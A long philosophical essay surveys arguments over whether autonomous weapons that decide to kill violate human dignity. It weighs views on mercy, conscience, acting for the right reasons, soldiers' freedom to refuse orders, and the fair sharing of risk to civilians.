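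Custom can plausibly make an act insulting even if nobody intends an insult. An army that left enemy bodies in a ditch would insult them, even if it only meant to save time. But if people came to think of armed robots as they now think of torpedoes, sending one would no longer express anything, and Sparrow's objection would no longer apply, even though the weapon and the death would be the same. People's present revulsion is also hard to interpret. Someone who recoils from killer robots may be imagining a malfunction or remembering a film, and have no view about respect for enemy soldiers. Skerker and colleagues are similarly cautious about the survey evidence that Sparrow cites.

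They propose a replacement in which the man in the field has a definite right. On their account, soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked and gain permission to attack each other, but they give up that right only to agents who can weigh moral reasons and understand why those reasons have authority. A machine has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die, so it cannot understand what a life is worth. An officer who sends one to kill therefore breaks the terms on which enemy soldiers exposed themselves to attack.

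This meets Zając's request for a named wrong. But it depends on the doctrine that soldiers on both sides have equal moral permission to kill, which many philosophers reject. Skerker and colleagues don't defend the doctrine in full, because their main aim is to explain why people find these weapons repugnant. The contract's terms are also hard to determine, because nobody signed it. If they are whatever reasonable soldiers would accept, a soldier might care more about whether his attacker will let him surrender than about whether it has projects. If machines turn out to be better at letting soldiers surrender, he would have reason to include them in the contract.

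### Mercy

Heyns also argues that a machine removes the target's last hope, which is to appeal to the enemy's humanity. He admits that modern war seldom offers a real chance to do this, but says that nothing so far has ruled it out completely. His example is Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a badly damaged American bomber in December 1943. Stigler escorted it to safety, although shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross.

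Zając thinks the argument from mercy is the only argument from dignity he reviews that is both valid and impossible to restate as another kind of objection. In his view, the others either are worries about broken laws or bad consequences, or demand attitudes that few human soldiers have ever had. The argument from mercy is different because a machine could follow every law of war and still lack mercy.

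He then argues that mercy of this kind is worth less than people suppose. They admire it partly because soldiers who spare armed enemies also tend to treat prisoners and civilians well, but a machine could do one without the other. His example is Ulysses Grant, the Union commander in the American Civil War, who saw Confederate troops crowding across a bridge as they abandoned Richmond. Grant did not have the heart to turn his artillery on them, and he expected to capture them soon anyway. For the next week his own men had to fight some of those troops in desperate battles, while he worried that the rest would escape and become guerrillas. Grant at least knew the wider situation and had the authority to put his men at risk. A private usually lacks both that knowledge and that authority, so he is not entitled to endanger his comrades by sparing an enemy. Zając concludes that in a just war such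 acts probably do more harm than good on average, and that soldiers in an unjust war should not be fighting at all.

The second half of that conclusion is drawn too quickly. On most accounts of just war, at least one side in every war lacks a just cause. When soldiers on that side hold their fire, they usually prevent a wrongful death. Anyone deciding whether to allow a weapon has to consider both sides, because both will use it. Zając accepts part of this for wars like the First World War, where conscripts on opposing sides had good reason to spare one another and sometimes kept unspoken truces.

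He also makes an exception for children and others whom an army forces to fight. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier, has described how his small unit was watching a village used by the Taliban when a child of about six came out to act as a spotter. Leaving her alone meant failing the mission and perhaps facing an attack by a much larger force. The soldiers did not consider shooting her an option. Zając calls the worry about such cases genuine, but thinks commanders could address most of it by giving machines stricter orders wherever children might be fighting. A force of robots could also spare the child while risking only equipment.

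These orders would be a form of mercy, granted in advance by the commander. They would cover only the situations the commander had foreseen, whereas Stigler acted on what he saw from his cockpit. This supports keeping a person able to call off an attack, which is a much weaker requirement than a ban. Human feeling can also harm the target, since an enemy capable of mercy can also act out of hatred. Zając notes that machines are unlikely to rape or humiliate anyone. A wounded man might reasonably prefer to face a machine that will always accept his surrender.

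Zając's title points to a further difficulty, which is that nobody has a right to mercy. If the officer owed it to the man in the field, it would not be mercy. Heyns can answer that a person may have a right to ask for something without having a right to receive it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone under sentence of death the right to seek a pardon, but leaves the government free to refuse. However, a condemned prisoner knows about the sentence in time to ask for a pardon, while the man in the field learns of the missile too late to ask for mercy, if he learns of it at all.

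A common retort is that a dead man is no worse off because a machine chose him. Heyns replies that the living are affected, since they know that they may die this way. Birnbacher partly agreed, at least about civilians. According to Sharkey's *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), he thought that constant dread of an unpredictable and inscrutable weapon could hurt people so badly as to violate their dignity, much as torture does. But remotely piloted drones can cause dread too, so this harm is not specific to machines deciding to kill. A better reply is that people can wrong someone who never feels it, for instance by betraying a friend's secret without her finding out. The retort therefore defeats the claim that the man in the field suffers more in case (c), but does not show that nobody wronged him.

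### The people in whose name the machine kills

Rosert and Sauer think the effect on the society that sends the machine matters even more. When soldiers kill, some of them carry the memory for the rest of their lives, and through them their society bears a moral burden for its wars. If nobody bears it, Rosert and Sauer fear, people may lose touch with democratic and humanitarian norms. Heyns similarly holds that part of a person's dignity is the ability to make moral choices and answer for them, and that citizens may lose this when machines kill in their name.

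Renic and Schwarz worry about the same loss among the people who operate the weapons. They begin with a letter that the philosopher Günther Anders wrote in 1959 to Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who had played a minor part in bombing Hiroshima and was by then a psychiatric patient tormented by guilt. Anders feared that technology could use people like screws in a machine, in actions whose effects they could not imagine and would never have approved. But Eatherly's guilt also shows that someone with a small part in a vast technical operation can still feel responsible for what it did.

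The argument has the advantage of not requiring the man in the field to have a complaint. But much of it is a prediction about how societies and soldiers will change, and whether that prediction is true does not depend on any claim about dignity. Birnbacher would also object that dignity belongs to individuals, not societies. Sharkey finds this objection contentious, because each decision left to a machine might still violate a particular person's dignity.

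Without the prediction, the claim is that people degrade themselves by arranging not to make a grave choice. But the officer made a grave choice by switching on the machine. Heyns accepts that when people keep meaningful human control, autonomous weapons can increase their control over the results of their actions and so enhance their dignity. The objection then applies only where the officer has too little control, which is also where Asaro's argument was strongest.

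Some defenders of these weapons regard the missing burden as a benefit. Renic and Schwarz cite some who argue that machines could spare soldiers moral injury, the lasting damage people can suffer after doing things they believe to be wrong. Rosert and Sauer describe the same relief as a society outsourcing its moral burdens. Their concern is reasonable, but requiring a young conscript to live with a killing so that his fellow citizens stay in touch with their values comes close to using him as a means, which is awkward for an argument from dignity.

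### Whether the word can carry the argument

Sharkey, a computer scientist who wants autonomous weapons banned, surveyed the uses of "dignity" and concluded that campaigners should not rely on it alone. Writers use the word for an inherent worth that no mistreatment can remove, and also for a standing that humiliation can destroy. Its meaning has also varied between cultures and over time. The psychologist Steven Pinker has called the concept "squishy", and the bioethicist Ruth Macklin thinks medical ethics could do without it.

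Which weapons violate dignity depends on what dignity means. If causing extreme suffering violates it, chemical weapons do so too. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists the capabilities that a life worthy of human dignity requires, such as living to a normal age and not having one's emotional development blighted by fear, and by that standard most weapons violate dignity. Autonomous weapons are different only if dignity requires that whatever decides to kill must be able to value a life, which is the point in dispute. Sharkey accepts that autonomous weapons compromise dignity, but not that they are unique in doing so. She finds it a more convincing objection that machines cannot distinguish civilians from fighters or judge whether an attack is proportionate. But engineers may one day build machines that can do both, which is the problem Rosert and Sauer hoped to avoid.

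Rosert and Sauer answer the charge of vagueness by noting that the law of war already depends on vague concepts, including "civilian" and "unnecessary suffering". This reply is fair but limited. Lawyers can work with those concepts because they agree about the central cases and argue about the borderline ones. They also agree that slavery and torture are central cases of violating dignity, but that agreement does not settle whether a quick and lawful death chosen by a machine violates it too.

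Others have tried to define the word more precisely. Chengeta (2016), in *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate*, defines humanity through ubuntu, a southern African idea often expressed as "I am because we are", and concludes that giving robots the power to decide who lives is inconsistent with it. If people owe their humanity to one another, it is easier to see why a killing that involves no other person might be troubling. Ubuntu would presumably also condemn a soldier's indifference.

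Pop considers the older sense of dignity as high rank, which the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has extended to everyone. If every human being now has the standing of a nobleman, it may be degrading to be killed by something lower. She objects that a bacterium is lower still, and nobody thinks an infection violates the patient's dignity. But no one sends the bacterium, whereas Roman courts sentenced some criminals to be killed by wild animals. That death was thought fit for slaves and people of low rank, and the insult came from the court, not the animals. Those executions were also agonising public spectacles, so it is hard to tell how much of the degradation was due to the animals' low standing. Pop adds that an argument from rank must still explain why an intelligent machine has to rank below a human being, without assuming that humans come first.

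Another complaint is that war degrades people whoever does the killing. Sharkey attributes a version of it to Saxton, who observed in 2016 that war generally compromises dignity because commanders sacrifice people for military objectives. He opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, though he worried that they would put more moral distance between soldiers and their targets. Because people often violate dignity too, a fair comparison is between the machine and the soldiers armies actually have, including soldier (b), although human violations do not excuse adding another way to violate dignity.

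### The soldier without conscience and the machine

Soldier (b) and the machine differ on objectification, but the difference does not clearly favour him. He can see that his target is a man and knows what death is, so he has the understanding that Heyns, like Rosert and Sauer, finds missing in a machine, but he does not use it. The machine is worse if the wrong lies in ignorance of what a life is, but if it lies in contempt, only soldier (b) can commit it, because holding a person in contempt requires knowing that he is a person.

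On the modest reading, Nagel's standard does not distinguish soldier (b) from the officer in case (c), since both aim at the man because he is a fighter. If respect also requires some regard for the man's life, soldier (b) and the machine both fail. Sparrow's argument from custom does separate the two cases, because people do not regard it as an insult to send a cold-hearted soldier into battle, and armies do so all the time without knowing it. Under the contract that Skerker and colleagues describe, soldier (b) differs from the machine because he has projects and will die one day. It is much less clear whether he understands the authority of moral reasons, so he may not be someone to whom enemy soldiers gave up their right.

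The harm to society from sending soldier (b) depends on why a human is needed. Heyns wants someone who chooses and can answer for the choice, and soldier (b) does choose. Rosert and Sauer want someone who feels the weight of that choice. On their view, a society that sent only men like soldier (b) to war would be handing off its moral burden almost as completely as one that sent machines.

Soldier (b) can no more show mercy than a machine can, because he has no compassion to act on. He might let the man go out of boredom or for a bribe, which a machine would not do, but that is luck rather than mercy. But someone who faces a human enemy can still hope for mercy, because he cannot tell whether he is facing soldier (a) or soldier (b), and he loses that hope once he knows that a machine will decide. If he is facing soldier (b), the hope is false, and it has a basis only because armies also contain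 people like soldier (a).

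## The view that whoever decides to kill must have a conscience

In his 2013 report to the United Nations, Heyns wrote that much of the opposition to autonomous weapons rests on the belief that a human must decide to use lethal force and, by deciding, take on the burden of each life lost, so that the death is on somebody's conscience. In the missile case, soldier (a) bears that burden, but soldier (b) and the machine do not. Heyns later wrote that machines should not have power over life and death because they "lack morality and mortality".

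The philosophers who have developed this argument mostly think that whoever kills a person should understand how serious that is and act on that understanding. On this view, the burden of having killed matters, even though the victim is dead either way, because it usually comes with having understood. Another argument is that people may take more care over a killing if they will have to live with it. That is probably true of some people, but it is a prediction about how well they will choose, and a machine that chose equally well would meet the same concern.

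### Moral judgement and rules

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wanted an objection that no improvement in technology could remove, and that would not also condemn machines most people welcome, such as driverless cars. They offer one argument about rules and another about reasons. The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), restates the argument about rules in three lines:

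1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can reduce moral judgement to a complete set of rules.
2. Nobody can do that.
3. So no machine can exercise moral judgement.

Most of the supporting arguments are for the second premise. The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtly someone drew up a moral code, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike that person as wrong. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that moral judgement relies on general principles at all. Philosophers who do believe in principles often concede that people need judgement to apply them. A rule against cruelty is no use to someone who cannot recognise cruelty, and a further rule for recognising it would also need judgement to apply.

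The first premise is much weaker. Purves and colleagues rely on Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, who held that a computer following explicit instructions could never reproduce the unspoken knowledge people use to make decisions. Danaher objects that a programmer need not write the principles down, because a machine can infer them from a large set of examples, or engineers might one day copy the workings of a human brain. Machine learning has since become the ordinary way to build such systems, so the premise is false as it stands. A defender could reply that a system trained on examples only imitates judgement. That would mean the machine lacks something else, perhaps consciousness, whether or not morality can be written down as rules.

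Purves and colleagues admit that their claims about morality and machines might be mistaken. They answer that the claims, if true, apply to every future machine, unlike complaints about today's sensors. This is correct, but as Danaher notes, it is little help to anyone who has to defend a worldwide ban based on two disputed philosophical claims.

They also concede that a machine without moral judgement might do better than a soldier with it. Soldiers make empirical mistakes, such as taking a camera for a gun, practical mistakes, such as firing a moment too late, and moral mistakes, when they know all the facts and still weigh them wrongly. A machine might make far fewer empirical and practical mistakes. Danaher imagines a soldier of sound moral judgement who picks a wrong target 20 per cent of the time, because he is slow and misreads the field, and a machine with no moral judgement that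 picks a wrong target 5 per cent of the time. It would be hard to tell the people living nearby that they should prefer the soldier.

### The racist soldier and the sociopathic soldier

The argument about reasons is meant to apply even to a machine that never picks a wrong target. Purves and colleagues think that people who make life-and-death decisions in war must act for the right reasons, which means doing a permissible thing because of the considerations that make it permissible. One common theory holds that acting for a reason requires a desire and a belief, while another holds that it requires an attitude of taking some fact to count in favour of the act. Purves and colleagues hold that machines have none of these states of mind, so a machine that kills the right man does not do it for the right reasons, or for any reason.

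Purves and colleagues borrow the requirement from the just war tradition, which requires any state that goes to war to have a right intention. Augustine and Aquinas were also concerned with the state of a soldier's will as he fought. Modern versions of the theory usually apply the requirement only to leaders, so Purves and colleagues need examples to show that it applies to soldiers too.

In the first, a man hates everyone of a certain ethnicity and longs to murder them, but knows he would not get away with it. Then a neighbouring state invades his country, and most of the invaders belong to the group he hates. His country has a just cause, so he joins the army and kills scores of enemy soldiers. He attacks only combatants and never causes excessive harm to civilians, but he always kills out of hatred. Purves and colleagues conclude that it would be wrong, other things being equal, to send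 this man to the front. If an army could send someone else who would achieve the same result without the hatred, it would have a strong moral reason to do so. His conduct breaks none of the usual rules, so they think the objection to sending him must lie in his reasons for killing.

A machine doesn't hate anyone, however, so Purves and colleagues replace the racist with a sociopath who takes no pleasure in hurting people but does not see harm to others as a reason against doing anything. He joins the same just war, perhaps because he loves following orders. He too kills scores of enemy soldiers within the rules, and he is good at it because their suffering means nothing to him. Purves and colleagues expect most readers to be uneasy about deploying him as well. He has no wrong reasons, so the unease must come from his lack of right ones, which a machine also lacks. They conclude that anyone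 troubled by deploying the sociopath should also be troubled by deploying the machine.

The sociopath closely resembles soldier (b). Purves and colleagues acknowledge that armies already contain some people like him, because recruiters cannot always screen them out. They reply that unavoidably enlisting a few sociopaths differs from adopting a policy of sending large numbers of them to fight, and that buying autonomous weapons would likewise be a policy. The distinction is fair, but it treats soldier (b)'s enlistment as a regrettable accident and leaves open whether the man he kills is wronged any less than the machine's victim.

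The conclusion is also more modest than the examples suggest. Purves and colleagues claim only that there is a serious reason against letting machines make these decisions, and that saving enough lives could outweigh it. Their objection would apply even to a landmine that could tell soldiers from children, but not to an ordinary landmine. Only the selective mine chooses whom to kill, and it would choose without the right reasons. They accept this odd result and add that the selective mine could still be the better weapon overall.

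### Whether motives affect permissibility

Many philosophers deny that a person's motives affect what he may do. In a 1991 article on self-defence, Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. She thought it would be absurd to tell him that the answer depends on what he would be intending as he dropped the bombs. He needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war, and examining his own intentions will not help. T. M. Scanlon developed the point in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), arguing that an agent's reasons usually affect the meaning of an act, and what others should think of the agent, but not whether the act was permissible. On this view, the racist and the sociopath kill permissibly, even though they are bad men.

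Purves and colleagues can accept much of this. Their examples are about whom an army should send, and an officer choosing between two soldiers may consider what each is like, just as he may consider how well each can shoot. They also cite a case from two other philosophers, in which someone gives Mary flowers either to cheer her up or to make her boyfriend jealous. Only the first motive is generous, and generosity makes the gift better. Similarly, a killing done for the right reasons might be better than an identical one done for bad reasons or none, even if both are permissible.

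Scanlon's work suggests a more damaging reply, since he observed that motives often matter because they predict what someone will do next. A man who longs to murder people of one ethnicity is dangerous when no one is watching or when he has custody of a prisoner. The example excludes this danger by assuming that he never breaks the rules, but readers may be unable to ignore it, either in his case or in the sociopath's. If the danger is what troubles them, the lesson for machines is that buyers should test them thoroughly.

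In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki (2021) thinks that the requirement applies only to commanders, who are responsible for what their soldiers do. If commanders give orders with the right intention, it is questionable whether the soldiers who follow them need the right intention too. He adds that armies want machines with no moral sense because such machines follow directions precisely, so the resemblance to a sociopath is deliberate. Purves and colleagues had already rejected the idea that official roles make motives irrelevant. People still care why a police officer made an arrest, even when it was part of her job. But they care mostly because police officers have discretion, and Dombrovszki's machine is supposed to have as little discretion as possible.

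Even if motives matter, an army need not prefer people, because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, argues that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reason is morally preferable to ordinary troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Judging by reasons alone, he would prefer humans only if they were ideal soldiers. This seems too harsh on ordinary troops. Someone choosing a carer for a relative might reasonably prefer a person who is usually kind to a device that is never unkind, because kindness has value beyond the absence of cruelty. It is much less clear whether killing for the right reasons has that kind of value.

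### Driverless cars

Purves and colleagues hoped their argument would not apply to driverless cars. But a driverless car may also have to determine who lives, for instance if its brakes fail and it will hit either one pedestrian or several. It would do so without acting for any reason.

They answer that cars exist to carry people safely and will rarely face such a choice, while a weapon will routinely make lethal decisions. Heyns similarly distinguishes harm that engineers design a car to avoid from force that they design a weapon to inflict. Dombrovszki disagrees. He says that enemy combatants are legitimate targets, so the comparison should count only accidental deaths of civilians, and that the difference is slight on that measure. He also asks how many lethal decisions are acceptable in the life of a machine.

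Leaving out the combatants misses the point, because the right-reasons requirement is supposed to apply above all to lawful killings. His question about numbers is better. If it is wrong to decide who dies without the right reasons, it is wrong even when it happens rarely. The difference in purpose is more persuasive, since most moral traditions treat aiming at a death as worse than causing one while trying to avoid it. If the requirement covers only decisions that aim at someone's death, it would condemn the weapon but allow the car. Purves and colleagues do not insist on this narrow version. They say they would not be greatly concerned if their argument did rule out driverless cars, because any machine that makes morally serious decisions ought to meet a high standard. People who expect those cars to prevent many deaths may find it hard to accept ruling them out.

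### Understanding what a killing takes away

Two of the three philosophers, Purves and Jenkins, later worked with Michael Skerker to change the argument. They acknowledged that the appeal to right reasons "cuts both ways", because if most soldiers kill from evil motives, a concern about motives is a reason to welcome machines. They instead proposed a contract between enemy soldiers, which does not depend on how many soldiers have good motives.

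The contract rests on a general duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones. A tourist isn't wronged when she has to obey a foreign police officer, because she has given up certain claims so that the police can protect the people who live there. Enemy soldiers give each other permission to attack for a similar reason. But only a being that can have duties can hold a permission. A business executive cannot hand his authority in a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. Likewise, on this view, an officer's permission to kill doesn't allow him to hand the killing over to a machine.

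Skerker and colleagues set a demanding standard for having duties. A boy who refrains from hitting his brother only because he fears punishment does not meet it, because he has to understand for himself why hitting is wrong. An adult who meets it can also choose not to exercise a right, as a landlord might delay evicting a tenant who fell behind on the rent because of illness. Someone who kills also has to understand what a life is worth to the person living it, and Skerker and colleagues think only a being whose own life matters to it can do so. People learn this by choosing projects and failing at some of them, and by coming to understand that they will die. Skerker and colleagues rank a machine below a sociopath in that respect, because a sociopath at least values his own life.

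But they also say that an army would wrong its enemies by sending trained dogs, children, or sociopaths who enjoy killing. Soldier (b) takes no pleasure in it, but he seems to be excluded too, because they rule out anyone who does not deliberate morally or feels no moral tension about killing.

The contract requires the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not a soldier uses it on a given day. A missile officer on a submarine never sees the people he kills, but he qualifies because he can grapple with what he is doing. So does the veteran who no longer feels much when he fires. This standard allows for the soldiers that armies actually have, but it gives the man in the field less than he might expect, because a soldier who has a conscience and never consults it still meets the contract's terms. Asaro would not accept a judge who was able to read the file but never opened it, and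 it is hard to see why an unused capacity should satisfy the person it was meant to respect.

A second difficulty concerns who does the killing. If the machine is simple, it is only a means, and the officer who has permission to kill does the killing. If it is sophisticated enough to follow the moral rules of war, perhaps it is also sophisticated enough to have duties, and enemy soldiers could then give it permission to kill them. Skerker and colleagues agree about simple machines, but reply that a sophisticated one might follow the rules better than people do just by making fewer empirical and practical mistakes, without understanding the rules. Such a machine would have enough agency that the officer would no longer be the one choosing targets, but not enough to have duties.

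This fits badly with their objection to Sparrow that a machine probably cannot come between the officer and the target unless it is a full moral agent. If that is right, the officer is still the killer in case (c), and the officer can certainly have duties.

Michael Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, makes a similar objection to the earlier argument about right reasons. Like Heller, he denies that these weapons make their own decisions, and he holds their designers responsible for the deaths. Skerker and colleagues answer that soldiers stand in a moral relation to whoever decides to use a weapon, not to whoever designed it. Otherwise, they argue, an enemy could lawfully attack a retired engineer for helping to design an aircraft thirty years earlier. This is a good reason not to put the designers in the soldier's place, but it doesn't show that the officer is no longer in that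 place.

### The freedom not to fire

Alex Leveringhaus, in his 2016 book *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons*, puts less weight on what a soldier understands than on what she can do. A soldier aiming at a lawful target can always decline to fire, and may do so out of pity even if neither her orders nor the law requires it. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it will attack whatever meets its criteria unless someone reprograms it or switches it off. Leveringhaus thinks the human ability to do otherwise is valuable in itself, so replacing the soldier with a machine loses something even when she would have fired.

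On this view, (a) and (c) in the missile case clearly differ. Until she fired, soldier (a) could still have decided not to. In (c), that possibility ended that morning, when the officer switched on the machine. Heyns describes the moment before firing as one in which a decision-maker says "It's lawful, but it's awful" and does not go ahead.

The German pilot Franz Stigler's encounter with an American bomber shows how someone can come to refuse to kill. On 20 December 1943 the bomber, flown by Charles Brown, was trying to get home after a raid on Bremen. German fighters and anti-aircraft fire had torn it open, the tail gunner was dead and several others were wounded. Stigler took off to shoot it down, came up behind it and saw nobody firing back. Through the holes in the fuselage he could see the crew tending one another. An earlier commander had told him he would personally shoot any of his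 pilots who fired on a man in a parachute, and Stigler decided these men were in the same position. He flew beside them to the coast, saluted and turned back. He told no one, because he could have faced a court martial and execution.

The law allowed Stigler to shoot, because the bomber had not surrendered and was still an enemy aircraft on its way back to base. Brown did go on to fly more missions. Stigler had a rule against shooting men in parachutes, and he saw that the reason for it also applied to an aeroplane full of wounded men, so he was not setting rules aside in favour of feeling. This is close to what McDowell meant by a judgement that no code contains in advance.

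The obvious objection is that a soldier who can hold her fire against a lawful target can also open fire on a prisoner, and no one can give her the first option while reliably withholding the second. A machine built to attack only lawful targets would have neither option. If lives are what matters, replacing soldiers with such machines might well be a good exchange, depending on how often soldiers take each option.

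Leveringhaus could reply that the freedom to murder and the freedom to spare are not equally protected. Law and discipline aim to stop soldiers from murdering but mostly leave them free to spare, so an army can reduce the first freedom without giving up the second. Technology could separate them further. A weapon might fire only when the machine has found a lawful target and a person has agreed, so that the person could prevent a killing but not start one. That arrangement would still allow what Stigler did and would exclude most of what people fear from soldiers. It also suggests that the value lies in being able to refuse. A soldier without a conscience could agree to fire too, but nothing about the man in the field would ever lead him to refuse.

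### Soldiers who refuse orders

Refusals also matter to people far from any battlefield, because rulers need soldiers to carry out their orders. Hannah Arendt wrote in *On Violence* (1970) that even a tyrant depends on the support of the people who do his killing, and that robot soldiers could end this dependence by letting one man destroy whomever he pleased. Human Rights Watch similarly warned in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* that a dictator with autonomous weapons could attack his own people without fearing that his forces would turn on him.

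The law relies on this check too. In October 1956 an Israeli border police unit shot dead dozens of Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim as they came home from work, unaware that a curfew had begun. The unit had orders to shoot anyone who was out, but officers nearby who had received similar orders let people through. The court that tried the killers held that soldiers must refuse an order whose unlawfulness is plain to the eye and revolts the heart, provided the eye is not blind and the heart is not corrupt. This test depends on the soldier having a conscience.

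Soldier (b) would meet part of this test. He checks the rules and would presumably refuse an order that clearly broke them, but he would obey the same order if a ruler changed the rules first. Engineers could program a machine to reject unlawful commands in the same way, but the people it is meant to restrain might also control its software. They could alter every machine at once, whereas they would have to persuade or frighten large numbers of soldiers, and some would still refuse.

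Soldiers have refused to shoot crowds, but they have also overthrown elected governments, and machines that obeyed only lawful civilian orders would make a coup harder. On balance the political argument still seems strong, particularly for police and troops at home. But it depends on a government needing the cooperation of many people who might refuse, which doesn't require a person to decide on each killing. If a dozen loyal officers approved every strike by ten thousand machines, the force would satisfy the requirement for a human decision, but a tyrant would need the cooperation of only those dozen officers.

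## The view that no human decision is required

Opponents of the human-decision requirement see no morally important difference between the two soldiers and the machine in the missile case. They argue that the man in the field was liable to be killed, nobody else was harmed, and it does not matter who or what chose him. Most of them are more interested in cases where people and machines perform differently, and especially in the civilians an attack kills by mistake.

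### A tolerable risk, fairly shared

Earlier defenders of autonomous weapons argued mostly from the number of lives the weapons could save. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) instead accept the assumption of just war theory that people have rights, which saving more lives overall does not simply override. They mainly argue against Robert Sparrow's 2007 claim that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a machine's war crime, because its designers built it to act in ways they could not predict, the commander did not control its choices, and the machine itself cannot suffer punishment.

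Simpson and Müller reply with an analogy to child soldiers. A child may be too young to bear full responsibility for a killing, but the adults who armed him are responsible, because they gave a dangerous task to someone unfit for it. Generals and politicians who deploy an unfit machine are responsible for the same reason.

Some deaths might still be nobody's fault. Engineers build a bridge to a required degree of reliability, which Simpson and Müller call its tolerance level. If a once-in-300-years flood sweeps the bridge away, perhaps no one is to blame, since a stronger bridge would have taken money from better uses. A weapon's tolerance level would specify how reliably it must attack only fighters. Public authorities would set the level, manufacturers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions for which the level was set. Anyone who failed to do their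 part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. But if everyone did their part and the level allowed for some errors, a machine could kill a civilian without anyone being to blame.

It may be wrong for the level to allow any errors, because the civilians never agreed to the risk. Simpson and Müller use a test from the philosopher James Lenman. Suppose 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11, but raises the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000, five times what it was. The second policy saves more lives but still seems unfair, because those million people have no reason of their own to accept it. On Lenman's view, anyone who imposes a risk must be able to justify it to each person who bears it.

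Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can pass this test, although the attacker's soldiers stay at home while enemy civilians remain in danger. They compare the risk these civilians face from machines with the risk they would face if people did the fighting. If machines make each civilian less likely to die, each has a reason to accept them, even though the soldiers gain more. Simpson and Müller therefore favor regulating autonomous weapons over banning them. They would require the risk to civilians to be lower than an all-human force would impose and as low as technology can feasibly make it.

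The first condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the average risk can fall while the risk to some people rises. Heyns's 2013 report to the United Nations notes that it is difficult to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. If machines killed fewer villagers overall but more of the farmers who carry tools, those farmers would be like Lenman's unlucky million, and the machines would fail the test.

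Simpson and Müller also consider that many people might prefer a higher risk of being killed by a human to a lower risk of being killed by a robot. They expect this aversion to fade, as shoppers' reluctance to use self-checkouts did. It may well fade, but villagers' current fears are hard to disregard if the test is what each villager has reason to accept.

### Better than the soldiers armies have

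Ronald Arkin is a roboticist at Georgia Tech whose work on these weapons had some funding from the United States Army. He argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that a machine need not be perfect as long as it behaves better than human soldiers do. His comparison is with real soldiers, who may be frightened, exhausted or out for revenge. In one army survey in Iraq, soldiers were often unwilling to report a comrade for killing a civilian.

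A machine does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when the target is uncertain. It can have better sensors, combine information faster and act without anger. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin says this probably contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A machine working alongside soldiers could also report their crimes.

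Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* applies Arkin's design to the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The design blocks a shot unless the target satisfies every rule in its program, and those rules would normally include the coordinates of hospitals. The essay concludes that the machine would not have fired on its own. This is plausible only if someone had already loaded the right coordinates, so the machine would still have depended on human care.

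In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin suggests that if machines obeyed the law of war better than soldiers, there might be a moral imperative to use them. He notes that Human Rights Watch had made a similar argument for using precision-guided bombs in cities. But he expects success "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations where machines work alongside soldiers. He also supported Heyns's call for a moratorium until such weapons meet international standards.

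Most of Arkin's reasons would still hold if a human made the decision. A remotely controlled robot is as expendable as an autonomous one, a soldier can use better sensors, and software can warn crew members when they are ignoring contrary evidence. Only speed and freedom from emotion are clearly reasons to let the machine decide. If crews with all these aids killed fewer civilians than machines did, Simpson and Müller's second condition would favour the crews. Opponents of the requirement can accept that, because they value a human decision as a safety measure, wherever it works.

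Heyns objected in 2013 that machines built to meet the minimum standard for soldiers could never exceed it, as people sometimes do. That is a loss, but a villager at risk from a mistaken attack would probably gain more from a higher minimum than from the chance that a soldier will be exceptionally kind.

### Sparing one's own soldiers

In *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), Erich Riesen builds on Bradley Strawser's 2010 defense of drones, which held that commanders in a just war should not expose their soldiers to unnecessary risk of death. Strawser himself opposed autonomous weapons and later co-wrote the argument about right reasons. Riesen thinks that Strawser's principle supports these weapons once it also covers psychological harm and "moral risk", the risk of becoming culpable for a wrongful killing. A drone pilot in Nevada is safe from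 enemy fire but can still suffer trauma or guilt. On this argument, an army has a strong reason to use autonomous weapons even if they perform only as well as human crews.

In a summary for the Blog of the APA, Riesen imagines a possible strike on a house containing three terrorists and three civilians. Either one commander decides, or a panel of eleven ethicists, civilians and officers votes. Even if both are equally likely to decide correctly, Riesen prefers the panel, because if the strike is a mistake, each member bears only part of the blame. He compares blame to pain, saying it is better for a hundred people to feel one unit each than for one person to feel a hundred. An autonomous weapon would similarly spread the blame for mistakes among designers, testers, regulators and commanders.

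Riesen's view reverses the argument from conscience, which holds that somebody should feel the full weight of a killing. He is right that young soldiers carry a great deal of guilt for wars that other people chose. But he may be wrong that blame is divided among the people involved, since each of several people who kill someone together can be fully to blame. And if each person's share of blame is small enough to bear, people may ignore it. Riesen answers that diluted responsibility cannot make a machine careless. However, it can make the people who design and test the machine careless, and the machine's behaviour depends on their work.

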